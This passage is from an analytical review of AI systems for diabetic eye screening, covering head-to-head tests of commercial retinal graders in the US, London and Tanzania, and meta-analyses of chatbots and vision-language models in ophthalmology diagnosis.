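| Rwanda | Results 3 to 5 days later | 51% | 40% | 1.3 |
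| Thailand, Google's system | Human grading | 89% | 71% | 1.3 |

Leigh and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low because the results were inconsistent (I² was 92%) and publication bias was possible. The table shows how poorly the average fits. Attendance roughly tripled in the three American studies and rose by about 30% in the other three, so no study found a relative risk close to 1.89. Part of the contrast is arithmetic. In Thailand, 71% of the comparison group attended, so the relative risk could not have exceeded 1.4 even if everyone in the AI group had come. (The review's text gives 77% for that group, which would lower the relative risk to 1.15.)

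Two of the American studies compare groups that are not alike. In the trial of young people, the 64% is 16 of the 25 patients the AI had flagged, while the 22% is 18 of 83 patients staff had told to have a routine eye examination. People who have just learned that they may have eye disease have a stronger reason to see a doctor. The reviewers judged this randomised trial at low risk of bias, but randomisation does not make a flagged subgroup comparable with a whole control group. The EyeArt study has the same problem, and its staff also telephoned patients to arrange appointments.

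Four of the six studies combined AI with other help, such as phone calls, text reminders, education or treatment advice. Three counted ungradable images as a reason for referral, and between 29% and 58% of images in those studies were ungradable. Many of the people who attended may therefore have been referred because of a poor photograph.

The Rwandan trial comes closest to isolating the effect of immediate results on referral attendance. It used AI to decide who needed referral in both groups, then randomly assigned patients to hear the result at once or after human grading a few days later. Immediate results raised attendance from 40% to 51% (P = 0.048). The AI was equally accurate in both groups, so accuracy cannot explain the difference. A human grader on site could also give immediate results, though in most of these studies the usual human grading took place remotely and later.

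The effect on patients depends on several steps, and an accuracy study measures only one of them:

$$\text{share of cases seen by a specialist} = \text{share screened} \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{attendance}$$

Suppose a programme screens everyone. If human graders have a sensitivity of 90% and 40% of referred patients attend, as in Rwanda when results were delayed, 36% of people with referable retinopathy reach a specialist. An AI system with a sensitivity of only 85% would get 43% of them there if attendance were 51%. At 40% attendance, even perfect graders would get only 40% there.

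The reviewers' summary overstates the benefit by reporting about one additional completed referral for every four patients screened, when their figures are for every four patients referred. A programme that refers 10% of the people it screens would have to screen about 42 people for each additional attendance. The attendance figures also include people with false-positive results, who gain little from the visit.

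Getting patients screened may be the weakest step in the United States. Eyes On Eyecare cites insurance claims from 2021 to 2023 in which clinics billed for automated retinal analysis 3,440 times in 154,136 diabetic eye imaging visits (2.2%). Wang and colleagues attribute the low use partly to the average payment, about $40 in 2023, and to the cost of cameras and of connecting the software to clinics' computer systems.

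## Independent head-to-head tests of commercial systems

Even a meta-analysis of a single product combines studies with different patients, cameras and graders. In a head-to-head test, researchers run several products on the same images and judge them by the same reference standard, so differences between the results come from the products. Ong and colleagues counted only 10 such tests among 131 published evaluations of approved eye devices. Independent teams have published head-to-head tests for diabetic retinopathy in the United States, England and Tanzania, which provide a check on the reviews' averages.

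### Seven anonymous systems in the United States

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies on images of American veterans with diabetes. The researchers had invited 23 companies. Each participating company sent a workstation with its software locked, and the researchers ran it without an internet connection. The images came from 34,901 screening visits in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018, and no company had used any of them to develop its system.

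Every system already had regulatory approval or was in clinical use somewhere. Measured against the original grades, their sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. In a 2025 commentary in The Lancet Digital Health, *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues note that these results were worse than the companies' own.

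The definition of disease probably explains part of the gap. The veterans' health service refers people with any retinopathy, however mild, and the study also counted ungradable images as referable.

| Original grade | Visits | Share of "referable" visits |
|---|---|---|
| Ungradable | 3,861 | 46% |
| Mild retinopathy | 3,321 | 39% |
| Moderate or worse retinopathy | 1,283 | 15% |

Most other studies would count only the last group as referable. If a system read a photograph that the graders had rejected and found no disease, the study counted this as a missed case. A sensitivity of 51% therefore does not mean that a system missed half of the people who needed treatment.

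The ungradable images also undermine the paper's explanation for why positive results were more often correct in Seattle (42% to 63% of the time) than in Atlanta (25% to 39%). Lee and colleagues suggest that retinopathy was more common in Seattle, at 30% of visits against 15%. But those figures include ungradable images, which made up 16% of visits in Seattle and 2% in Atlanta, where staff routinely used dilating drops. Without the ungradable images, the figures were 13.7% in Seattle and 12.3% in Atlanta.

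For a stricter comparison, eye specialists regraded 735 visits without seeing the original grades. By this standard, the original graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%, and only one algorithm, labelled G, was not significantly worse than they were on either measure. Two others were more sensitive, at 93%, but less specific. (The published confidence intervals are too narrow. For both sensitivity and specificity, their width would require about 2,800 independent results.)

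The most worrying result concerns proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow on the retina. In gradable images, the original graders missed none of these cases, while algorithm A missed 26%. The percentage and the P value are both consistent with 11 missed cases out of 43, which gives a confidence interval for sensitivity of about 59% to 86%. Even 86% would be dangerously low for a screening programme. The team had agreed to keep the products anonymous, so hospitals could not tell which one to avoid.

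### Eight named systems in North East London

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) published results under the products' names in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. They invited 25 companies, and eight took part. The systems processed images from 202,886 consecutive visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022, of which 201,438 had complete grades. These came from 126,365 people. The companies supplied software to run on the team's secure server and had no access to the human grades.

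| Product | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | People without referable disease flagged | People with no retinopathy flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 26.4% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 60.1% | 50.6% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 95.8% | 25.5% | 13.2% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 98.7% | 44.0% | 38.9% |
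| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 19.1% | 8.6% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 13.5% | 4.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 24.6% | 18.2% |

Sensitivity for moderate-to-severe non-proliferative retinopathy was between 96.7% and 99.8%. The range for referable disease as a whole is wider because 76% of referable cases had mild retinopathy with signs of macular damage, and the systems detected between 79.5% and 98.3% of those cases.

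Few of the missed cases were urgent. Among 18,887 people with referable disease and good eyesight, each system missed between 5 and 24 people the programme had referred urgently for retinopathy. Most of the other missed patients went to a local clinic for repeat imaging within six months.

Retmarker had the lowest sensitivity, although Portugal's national screening service has used it for over a decade, according to Ong and colleagues. It is sold in Italy as DAIRET, and under that name it detected all 25 patients with referable disease in the 2025 test. That test included too few of these patients to establish high sensitivity. The confidence interval for its perfect score starts at 86%, and the system's sensitivity was lower in London.

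The study assessed the systems as triage tools. Human graders would still examine every flagged visit, so a false positive would take up a grader's time but would not by itself send anyone to hospital. The English programme requires its human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80%. Only Remidio met both standards, but the specificity standard matters less for triage because it exists to limit hospital referrals. MONA and Retmarker fell slightly short on sensitivity.

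Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* applies the London results to the 2.2 million people screened in England each year. It calculates that the "best-performing" system, MONA, would remove 1.7 million visits from the graders' queue and the worst, NEC, would remove 572,000. This ranking is based only on workload. At their London sensitivities, MONA would miss about 42,000 of the year's 268,000 referable cases, and NEC would miss about 3,500.

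Lee and colleagues' economic analysis has a similar limitation. They valued each algorithm by the grading time it saved, at $15 to $18 per visit if ophthalmologists do the grading and about half that if optometrists do. They first excluded the algorithms that missed too much moderate or worse disease, but of the three that remained, the one least sensitive for any retinopathy was valued highest because it flagged the fewest people.

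### What counted as positive and what counted as disease

In London, a positive result could mean any retinopathy, an image the software could not assess, or a technical failure. But the target was referable disease, so correctly detecting mild retinopathy in someone who did not need referral counted as a false positive. This accounted for about half of EyeArt's 68,000 false positives, about three quarters of MONA's, and about a third of NEC's. Six of the eight products also had a second approved threshold for more severe disease, which produced fewer false positives but had lower sensitivity.

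The sensitivities in the table exclude about 5,600 visits whose images human graders found ungradable. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted these visits as referable, sensitivity fell from 98.2% to 97.8% for EyeArt and from 84.2% to 75.2% for MONA. These figures imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of the ungradable visits and MONA about 36%. MONA may have read some of those images correctly, but a programme that relied on it would send many people home without the repeat examination or referral that human graders would have called for.

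The reference standard was the programme's own final grade. A second grader checked every visit at which the first had found retinopathy, but only 10% of those at which the first had found none. A case the first grader missed would therefore usually stay recorded as healthy, and a system's correct detection of it would count as a false positive. Rudnicka and colleagues cite earlier research which found that human graders miss 2% to 4% of referable cases. At 4%, about 1,000 cases would be wrongly recorded as negative, far too few to explain EyeArt's false positives. But if EyeArt had missed all of them too, its true sensitivity would be about 94%.

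The paper concludes that all eight systems did as well as or better than the first human graders on the severe grades. For proliferative disease, it compares the systems with the share of cases those graders marked as referable, which was 95.8%. But a system's result counted as positive if it found any retinopathy. The graders recorded some retinopathy in 98.4% of proliferative cases, which was enough to send the images to a second grader. Against the fairer figure of 98.4%, NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi did better than the graders and the other five did worse. The graders had an advantage, though, because their own grades often became the reference standard.

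### Accuracy by ethnicity and age

Most earlier tests were too small to compare how accurately systems detect the rarest and most serious disease in different groups of patients. Rudnicka and colleagues chose a sample of 200,000 visits to estimate sensitivity for proliferative retinopathy about equally precisely in White, Black and South Asian patients, which makes any difference in sensitivity between these groups easier to detect.

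| Product | Sensitivity: White, Black, South Asian | Flagged without referable disease: White, Black, South Asian |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99%, 98%, 99% | 71%, 69%, 69% |
| EyeArt | 98%, 99%, 98% | 36%, 48%, 40% |
| EyeCheckup | 96%, 94%, 96% | 62%, 57%, 60% |
| OphtAI | 92%, 87%, 89% | 25%, 27%, 26% |
| DRISTi | 91%, 84%, 86% | 54%, 38%, 39% |
| Remidio | 88%, 85%, 87% | 17%, 22%, 20% |
| MONA | 83%, 84%, 85% | 10%, 16%, 15% |
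| Retmarker | 88%, 80%, 83% | 33%, 24%, 19% |

For the severe grades, the paper reports no systematic differences by ethnicity, sex or deprivation, and a system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. The differences were larger for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi missed 16% of cases in Black patients and 9% in White patients, and Retmarker missed 20% and 12%. Chance cannot explain gaps this large in a sample this size.

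DRISTi also flagged far fewer Black patients without referable disease. Its diagnostic odds ratio was about 8.5 in both groups, so it distinguished patients with referable disease from those without it equally well. It behaved as if its threshold were higher for Black patients, although the threshold was the same for everyone. Age may explain part of this, because DRISTi flagged many more old people than young ones, and the paper's main table does not adjust the results by ethnic group for age.

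| Product | Sensitivity: age 30–44, age 75 and over | Flagged without referable disease: age 30–44, age 75 and over |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99%, 98% | 66%, 78% |
| EyeArt | 99%, 98% | 32%, 56% |
| EyeCheckup | 97%, 94% | 53%, 68% |
| OphtAI | 93%, 85% | 20%, 36% |
| DRISTi | 86%, 89% | 25%, 66% |
| Remidio | 90%, 82% | 14%, 28% |
| MONA | 89%, 76% | 11%, 17% |
| Retmarker | 86%, 82% | 17%, 40% |

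All eight systems flagged more people without referable disease in the oldest group, and seven of them also detected a smaller share of the disease. A different threshold would not solve both problems, because raising it to reduce false positives would make the systems miss even more disease. The likely cause is poor images, since cataracts and small pupils are common in old age. Human graders in North East London had the same difficulty, marking active proliferative retinopathy as referable in 98% of patients aged 30 to 44 but 93% of those aged 75 and over.

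If ungradable images count as referable, MONA's sensitivity in the oldest group falls to 59%. MONA would therefore be much less accurate in a programme that screens mainly older people than it was overall.

Ethnicity is also a rough proxy for the retinal colour that a camera records. Retinal Physician describes a retinal pigment score, which measures the background colour of the retina from the photograph. Scores overlap considerably between ethnic groups. Reporting accuracy by this score would show more directly whether pigmentation affects a system's results.

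### EyeArt and the pooled estimates

EyeArt is the only product in the London test that also has its own meta-analyses in the previous section. In London, its sensitivity was higher than Wang and colleagues' pooled estimate, but it flagged about twice as many people without referable disease as their average implies. The table compares both results with those of the largest American study, *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, which tested version 2.0. The last two rows apply each result to 10,000 people, 3% of whom have referable disease.

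| | American study, version 2.0 | Wang and colleagues' average | London, version 3.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.3% | 95% | 98.2% |
| Specificity | 91.1% | 81% | 60.2% |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 107 | 81 | 82 |
| Missed cases | 26 | 15 | 5 |
| False positives | 860 | 1,840 | 3,860 |

EyeArt's diagnostic odds ratio in London was almost exactly what the pooled sensitivity and specificity imply. EyeArt therefore distinguished referable disease from its absence about as well as expected from the meta-analysis, but it detected more cases and produced many more false positives. A lower threshold would produce this pattern, but differences in patients, cameras and definitions could too.

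Like version 3, the earlier version 2.1 had a high false positive rate. In 2021, Heydon and colleagues reported that it had a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 54% in a test on about 30,000 people in the English programme. If an English programme had used Wang's average to plan its workload for the 171,000 London visits without referable disease, it would have expected about 33,000 false positives but had 68,000.

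On average, the eight London systems were about as sensitive as the reviews reported, but much less specific. Their mean sensitivity was 91% and their mean specificity was 63%, compared with 95% and 92% in Uy and colleagues' review of prospective studies and 88% and 91% in Alqahtani and colleagues' review. No London system reached 90% specificity. Counting mild retinopathy as a false positive explains only part of the gap, because mean specificity was still only 72% among people with no retinopathy.

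A lower threshold cannot explain the rest of the difference. The averages from Uy's team correspond to a diagnostic odds ratio of about 230, while the London systems had odds ratios between 9 and 82. Some of this difference arises because the London study counted technical failures as positive, whereas Uy and colleagues excluded ungradable images. The London study also enrolled consecutive patients, so it included doubtful cases that easier samples lack.

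In the London results, the standard deviation between the eight systems on the logit scale was about 1.1 for sensitivity and 0.9 for specificity. The patients, cameras and graders were the same for every system, so this heterogeneity came from the products alone. With that much variation, a review that averages over products would have a wide prediction interval even if every study in it were flawless.

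### Four systems in Tanzania

In August 2026, Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues published the first comparison of commercial systems in an African population in *Diabetes Care*. They used 2,068 photographs of 689 people from a regional screening programme in Kilimanjaro. Graders trained in the English programme set the reference standard, and a senior grader settled disagreements. The International Centre for Eye Health, which led the study, reports in its summary, *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026), that four of the 26 systems the team identified met the criteria, took part and allowed open publication.

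Three of the four had also taken part in London. The table counts ungradable images as referable in both places.

| Product | London version | Sensitivity: London, Tanzania | Specificity: London, Tanzania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remidio (Medios AI) | Not stated | 80.3%, 93.7% | 80.9%, 70.3% |
| MONA | Not stated | 75.2%, 89.5% | 86.5%, 76.8% |
| OphtAI | 2.3 | 83.5%, 83.9% | 74.5%, 79.0% |
| SELENA+ | Did not take part | –, 91.8% | –, 72.9% |

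The summary gives no version numbers for the Tanzanian test, so the software may have changed between the two.

OphtAI was the most sensitive of the three shared products in London and the least sensitive in Tanzania. It also went from the least specific to the most specific. A Tanzanian programme that used the London results to choose the most sensitive product would therefore have chosen the least sensitive one. OphtAI's sensitivity barely changed, but Remidio and MONA each gained more than 13 percentage points of sensitivity and lost about 10 points of specificity. Lower threshold settings in Tanzania would have this effect, but different cameras or patients could also have caused it.

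Referable disease was more common and more advanced in Tanzania than in London. In Tanzania, 55% of patients had referable disease, compared with about 12% of the London visits with gradable images. A quarter of the referable cases in Tanzania were proliferative, compared with 8% in London. Advanced disease is easier to detect, and three of the systems found all 93 proliferative cases, while SELENA+ missed one.

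Cleland's team did not design the study to find the best system. It included 379 people with referable disease and 310 without, so the margins of error are about three to four percentage points for sensitivity and five for specificity. Small differences between the products therefore mean little.

The systems also differed in whether they could work offline. Medios AI works without an internet connection as standard, and SELENA+ can be supplied in a version that does. The makers of MONA and OphtAI said they could potentially offer this. In a clinic with an unreliable connection, offline use may matter more than a few percentage points of specificity.

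### Which companies take part

Most companies invited to these tests did not take part. Five of 23 joined in the United States and eight of 25 in London. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, and Google were invited to both tests and joined neither, although their systems have some of the best-known published evidence. AirDoc and Retina-AI Health took part in the anonymous American test but not in the London test, where they were invited to have their products tested under their own names.

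Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have declined because they feared poor results, and that those that accepted may have developed their systems on similar populations. A programme choosing between the eight products can still use the comparison, because this self-selection does not make the result for EyeArt or MONA wrong. But if weaker systems tend to stay out, the average accuracy of all commercial products is probably lower than that of the eight tested in London.

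The platform used in the London study kept companies from choosing the images or analysing the results, but each company still chose whether to be tested. Moorfields Eye Hospital, one of the institutions behind the study, therefore overstates the platform's independence in its announcement, *World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*, which says that the platform removes any biases that can come from companies wanting to sell their software. One participant, NEC, also supplies the software that the North East London programme uses to store its screening data, though the study team kept the grades separate from the images and did not share the grades with any vendor.

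Cleland, Tufail and colleagues argue that open, independent comparisons should become the norm. They liken the anonymous American results to a cancer trial that shows a drug prolongs life but withholds the drug's name. Under their proposal:

- Researchers define the clinical use and the minimum accuracy in advance, and register the study.
- They invite every approved product intended for that use and publish the list of companies invited.
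- Companies may take part only if they agree that the results will appear under their product's name.
- Researchers repeat the test as new products and versions appear.

The third condition matters because a company with poor results would have an obvious reason to withdraw if it could do so after seeing them. The fourth would help because a company may replace the tested version before the paper appears, a problem that affects every result in this section.

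Most of the commentary's nine authors had worked on the London or Tanzanian tests, so they were recommending their own method. They acknowledge that a company that already has regulatory approval and favourable data risks losing sales if an independent test goes badly. They say testing would give the company credibility and show where its algorithm needs improvement, but these benefits may not persuade a company whose product already sells well.

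Anonymity does not seem necessary to recruit companies. The American team offered it and recruited 22% of the companies it invited, while the London team recruited 32% without it. London had a stronger incentive to offer, because its results would go to the people who decide what the English programme buys. The commentary proposes that journals require authors to name the products they test, and that health services recommend named comparisons when they buy. The second proposal is likely to have more effect on companies that now decline, because it would give them a financial reason to take part.

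## Reviews of chatbots and general-purpose models in eye diagnosis

The companies in the London and Tanzanian tests supplied software built to grade retinal photographs. Since 2023, researchers have also tested general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on eye disease. A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text how to write replies to questions, and a vision-language model also accepts images. Developers did not design these general-purpose models for ophthalmology, but anyone with an internet connection can give one a retinal photograph and ask what is wrong.

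### How a chatbot differs from a dedicated classifier

A dedicated classifier produces a score with a fixed threshold, but a chatbot writes a reply, so researchers need a rule for converting replies into results. If a chatbot writes that the optic disc looks suspicious, drusen are also present and a specialist should examine the eye, researchers could count the reply as positive for glaucoma, for AMD, for both or for neither. *EyeVQA* (2026) compared 14 vision-language models using prompts that required a set answer format and pattern-matching software that extracted the answers. Replies that fit no category raise the same problem as ungradable images.

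The wording of the question, or prompt, partly serves as the threshold for a positive result. A prompt that asks for every disease the model cannot rule out will probably produce more positive results than one that asks for the single most likely diagnosis. Researchers can ask for a probability instead, but then they must check its calibration, for example, whether about 80% of the eyes given an 80% probability have the disease. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 187 studies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* and found that only five examined calibration or uncertainty.

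The same prompt can also produce different answers, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging*, put 226 multiple-choice questions to six models three times each. Depending on the model, one of the three answers differed from the other two on 39% to 43% of the questions. Answers were probably unstable on more than half of the questions, because even a model choosing at random between two equally likely options would give the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases. Each model's overall accuracy hardly changed from run to run, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. That is reassuring for someone comparing models, but a patient could still get a different answer if the same question were asked again.

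Finally, developers replace these models quickly. Zhang and colleagues list three releases of GPT-4o between May and November 2024, and note that most papers give only the major version. Reviewers of chatbots can face as many versions within one year as reviewers of EyeArt had to combine from ten years of studies.

### Two meta-analyses

Zhang and colleagues searched four databases up to 17 November 2024 and included 187 studies. Of these, 170 tested a ChatGPT model, and only 19 used images. The reviewers pooled results only for diagnosis, using 17 studies that scored open-ended answers as right or wrong. These studies supplied 28 results, 21 of them from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

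| Group | Results | Share correct (95% CI) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28 | 59% (49–69) | 94.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 65% (50–77) | 90.6% |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 56% (40–70) | 93.2% |
| Text only | 25 | 62% (52–71) | 91.9% |
| Images and text | 3 | 41% (12–77) | 96.9% |
| Retinal disease | 3 | 48% (9–90) | 99.4% |

A rough calculation from the overall confidence interval gives a prediction interval of about 12% to 94%, so the average is almost no help in predicting how a model would do on a new set of cases. The reviewers likewise call the meta-analysis exploratory and write that the average represents almost no specific clinical context. They treated models tested on the same cases as independent, which makes the confidence interval less reliable.

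GPT-4 appears to do worse than its predecessor. The reviewers attribute this to one study that tested only GPT-4, on 422 unusually difficult cases, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance (P is about 0.4 by a rough calculation). They describe the lower figure for images as self-evident. Images may well have been harder, but three results are too few to establish this, and the same calculation gives a P value of about 0.3.

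The review does not rate risk of bias because, Zhang and colleagues say, no validated tool exists for studies of medical AI. That is a weak reason, since other reviewers have used PROBAST, the tool for prediction models that both 2026 AMD reviews adapted. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, used it on 83 studies of generative AI from all medical specialties, published between June 2018 and June 2024. They rated 63 of the 83 at high risk of bias, including ten of the 11 eye studies, mainly because test sets were small and it was unclear what the models' training data contained.

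Half of the eye studies had 22 cases or fewer, and the smallest had six. If a model gets 60% of 22 cases correct, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. The largest study had 422 cases, more than the other ten combined. The two teams seem to have interpreted that study differently, because Takita and colleagues list it as multiple choice, while Zhang and colleagues excluded multiple-choice results from their average. It may have contained both multiple-choice and other questions.

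Takita and colleagues found that the models were correct 52.1% of the time across all specialties (interval 47.0% to 57.1%). Expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate. Non-experts were 0.6 points more accurate, but the interval, from 14.5 points worse to 15.7 points better, is too wide to show that models and non-experts are equally good. The team found no significant difference between ophthalmology and general medicine.

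### Exam questions, written cases and images

Models do best on exam questions. *An updated analysis of large language model performance on ophthalmology speciality examinations* (Abbas, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2023 test with newer models. All six improved on the earlier versions, and some scored above the best human candidates, according to Eyewire's *International study shows large language models now excel on ophthalmology specialty exams*. In *A comparative analysis of DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek-R1-Lite, OpenAi o1 Pro*, the best of four models answered 83.4% of 493 board-style questions correctly. These tests measure knowledge of ophthalmology, which is not enough on its own to identify disease in a photograph.

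A written case is closer to practice, but somebody has already examined the eye and described the findings. If the case mentions a swollen optic disc with blurred edges, the model doesn't have to recognise those signs itself. Real referral letters are a better test than polished case reports because they contain the omissions and abbreviations found in ordinary practice. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* (Cardoso-Teixeira, Ambrósio and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems three times each on 3,831 real referrals written in Portuguese. However, the systems had to sort the referrals into 16 symptom categories, so the study measures how well they sort referrals rather than how well they diagnose disease.

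In one of the most recent studies using images, Gu's team tested the models in June 2026 on questions from OCTCases, a teaching website about retinal disease. They ran each model three times on each question and took the answer it gave at least twice.

| Model | Questions that need the image (151) | Other questions (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 74% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 Thinking | 73% | 87% |
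| Kimi 2.5 | 72% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 Instant | 70% | 87% |
| Grok 4 | 66% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 50% | 79% |

Every model scored lower on questions that required the image, although for Gemini 3 and Kimi 2.5 the gap could be due to chance. The eight questions that all six models got wrong all required an image. Only 41 of the 226 questions asked for a diagnosis, while 102 asked the model to recognise a finding or a part of the eye, so the best overall score of 77% does not measure diagnostic accuracy. It is also not comparable with the 41% for images in Zhang's meta-analysis, because those models had to name the diagnosis without a list of options, which is harder.

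Wang, Lin and Yang (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Large language models for ophthalmic examination understanding* and similarly found that models were generally more reliable at extracting structured information from examination results than at interpreting images freely.

Few studies compare a chatbot with a dedicated classifier on the same images. In *Exploring AI’s Potential in Papilledema Diagnosis to Support Dermatological Treatment Decisions*, GPT-4o was less accurate than both a dedicated network and ophthalmologists at detecting swelling of the optic nerve. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the result may not apply to its successors. Ophthalmic foundation models are a different group of systems, and their results can't be used to judge chatbots. They learn from large collections of eye images before researchers adapt them to particular tasks. AlphaGalileo's *AI foundation models offer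 a new vision for eye care* describes a review of ten of them, one of which had an AUC of 0.94 for diabetic retinopathy.

### Why the share of correct answers is not sensitivity

Suppose researchers give two models the same 100 cases, 20 of glaucoma and 80 of other eye diseases. Each model diagnoses 60 cases correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma cases called glaucoma | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
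| Other cases called glaucoma | 30 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Other cases given their correct diagnosis | 42 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
| Share correct | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity for glaucoma | 90% | 40% |
| Specificity for glaucoma | 62.5% | 97.5% |

Model A misses two cases of glaucoma and Model B misses 12, but the two would look identical in a meta-analysis of the share of correct answers. That share also depends on the mix of diseases in the test set. If the set had 80 glaucoma cases and 20 others, and each model's accuracy within each group stayed the same, Model A would score about 83% and Model B about 45%.

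A reviewer cannot build a 2x2 table for glaucoma from a paper that reports only "60% correct". The paper would have to give the true diagnosis and the model's final answer for every case, or a table cross-tabulating the two. It would also have to report how the researchers treated refusals and replies with several diagnoses. If glaucoma is third on a model's list, counting the reply as positive raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

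Even a complete table may not show how well a model would work in screening. Published case reports nearly always describe patients with a disease, often a rare one. A set of such cases has no healthy eyes, so it cannot show how often a model would wrongly diagnose disease in a healthy person.

Some studies report the figures a reviewer needs. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* tested whether a vision-language model could distinguish a type of tumour on the surface of the eye from benign growths. With an image and an expert's structured description, the model had a sensitivity of 82.5%, a specificity of 76.0% and an accuracy of 78.9%. The smallest numbers that fit all three figures are 33 of 40 tumours and 38 of 50 benign growths classified correctly, which would give a table with 7 false negatives and 12 false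 positives. Accuracy was 70.0% with the image alone, so the expert's description helped considerably. The researchers ran each case only once and caution that they had selected a narrow range of growths.

### Test cases in the training data

Developers train general-purpose models on huge collections of material from the internet, and most do not publish a list of what is in them. A published case may therefore be in the training data together with its diagnosis. This is called contamination. If a model answers a share *m* of the cases from memory,

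$$\text{measured accuracy} = m + (1-m) \times \text{accuracy on new cases}$$

A model that is right about half of new cases and remembers 20% of the test cases would score 60%.

*Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models* (2026) collected figures from published eye articles, matched the individual images to their captions, and released the result as training data for vision-language models. Captions often name the disease in the picture, so a model can be trained on an image together with its diagnosis. The dataset has a legitimate purpose, but a model trained on it should not be tested on cases from the same articles.

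Many test sets contain material that may have been in the models' training data. *Multimodal Performance of GPT-4 in Complex Ophthalmology Cases* follows an earlier test by the same team that used cases from the journal JAMA Ophthalmology, and the optic nerve images in the GPT-4o study came from a public repository. Takita and colleagues could not establish that the test was external for six of the 11 eye studies. Gu and colleagues switched off web browsing, which prevents a model from looking up answers online but not from reproducing answers in its training data. They acknowledge that the training data may have included the OCTCases questions and answers.

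Exposure makes results hard to interpret, even though it does not guarantee a correct answer, as the models' many errors on OCTCases show. If models remember text more easily than images, contamination could also account for part of the gap between the two kinds of question. Researchers could check for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on cases published before and after its training data ends. Reuse of public images in studies of dedicated classifiers mainly makes pooled results look too precise, whereas contamination can also inflate them.

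### How old the reviewed models are

| Review | Covers studies up to | Published | Delay | Age of evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takita | June 2024 | March 2025 | 9 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Zhang | November 2024 | October 2025 | 11 months | 2 years 1 month |
| Kim | April 2025 | February 2026 | 10 months | 1 year 8 months |

The third review, *How Far Have Large Language Models Advanced in Ophthalmology?* (Kim, Yin and colleagues, 2026), is a preprint that covers 91 studies. Only 23% used images, and only two reached a prospective pilot.

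Journals cause only part of the delay. Zhang and colleagues submitted their review five and a half months after the search, and peer review took just over four months. The primary studies were already behind the newest models when the reviewers found them. *Advanced analysis of leading large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, published in January 2026, tested GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Benchmark evaluation of multi-modal large language models for ophthalmic diagnosis*, published in June 2026, describes ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as state of the art, but Gu's team was testing ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 that same month.

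The pooled 59% therefore describes mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on written cases and is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy of today's chatbots. Gu's results are much more current, but OpenAI and Google have released newer models since June. Exam scores suggest that the newer models will answer ophthalmology questions more accurately. How much better they read retinal images is unclear without a test on the same images.

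### Keeping a review current

One remedy is a living review, which reviewers update on a fixed schedule. Kim and colleagues maintain a public repository for tracking new work, and they ran a small test of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and another recent model alongside their review. Frequent updating can remove most of the nine to 11 months between search and publication, but it cannot make the primary studies any newer.

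Retesting models as they are released would address the whole delay. Zhang and colleagues propose an open benchmark of exam questions, images and short cases, with automatic scoring and a public leaderboard, so that researchers could test each new model within hours. However, an open benchmark may soon enter the models' training data. A private set of images would avoid this, but the researchers would need to publish everything else: how they chose the patients, the prompts, the rule for converting replies into results, and a 2x2 table for each model version. With 400 diseased and 400 healthy eyes from different patients, the margin of error for a sensitivity of 90% would be about three percentage points. Smaller changes between versions might still be detectable because every version would be tested on the same images. Running a dedicated classifier on those images would show whether the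 chatbots had become as accurate.

A private test set may not stay private when researchers test a closed model, because they have to send the images to the company that runs it. They would need an agreement that the company will not keep the images or train on them. Sending images without the diagnoses exposes less than publishing both, and researchers could hold some images back to replace those already used. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem because a hospital can run them on its own computers. Researchers can also keep an old version of such a model and run it again years later, which they cannot do with a closed model once the company has withdrawn it.
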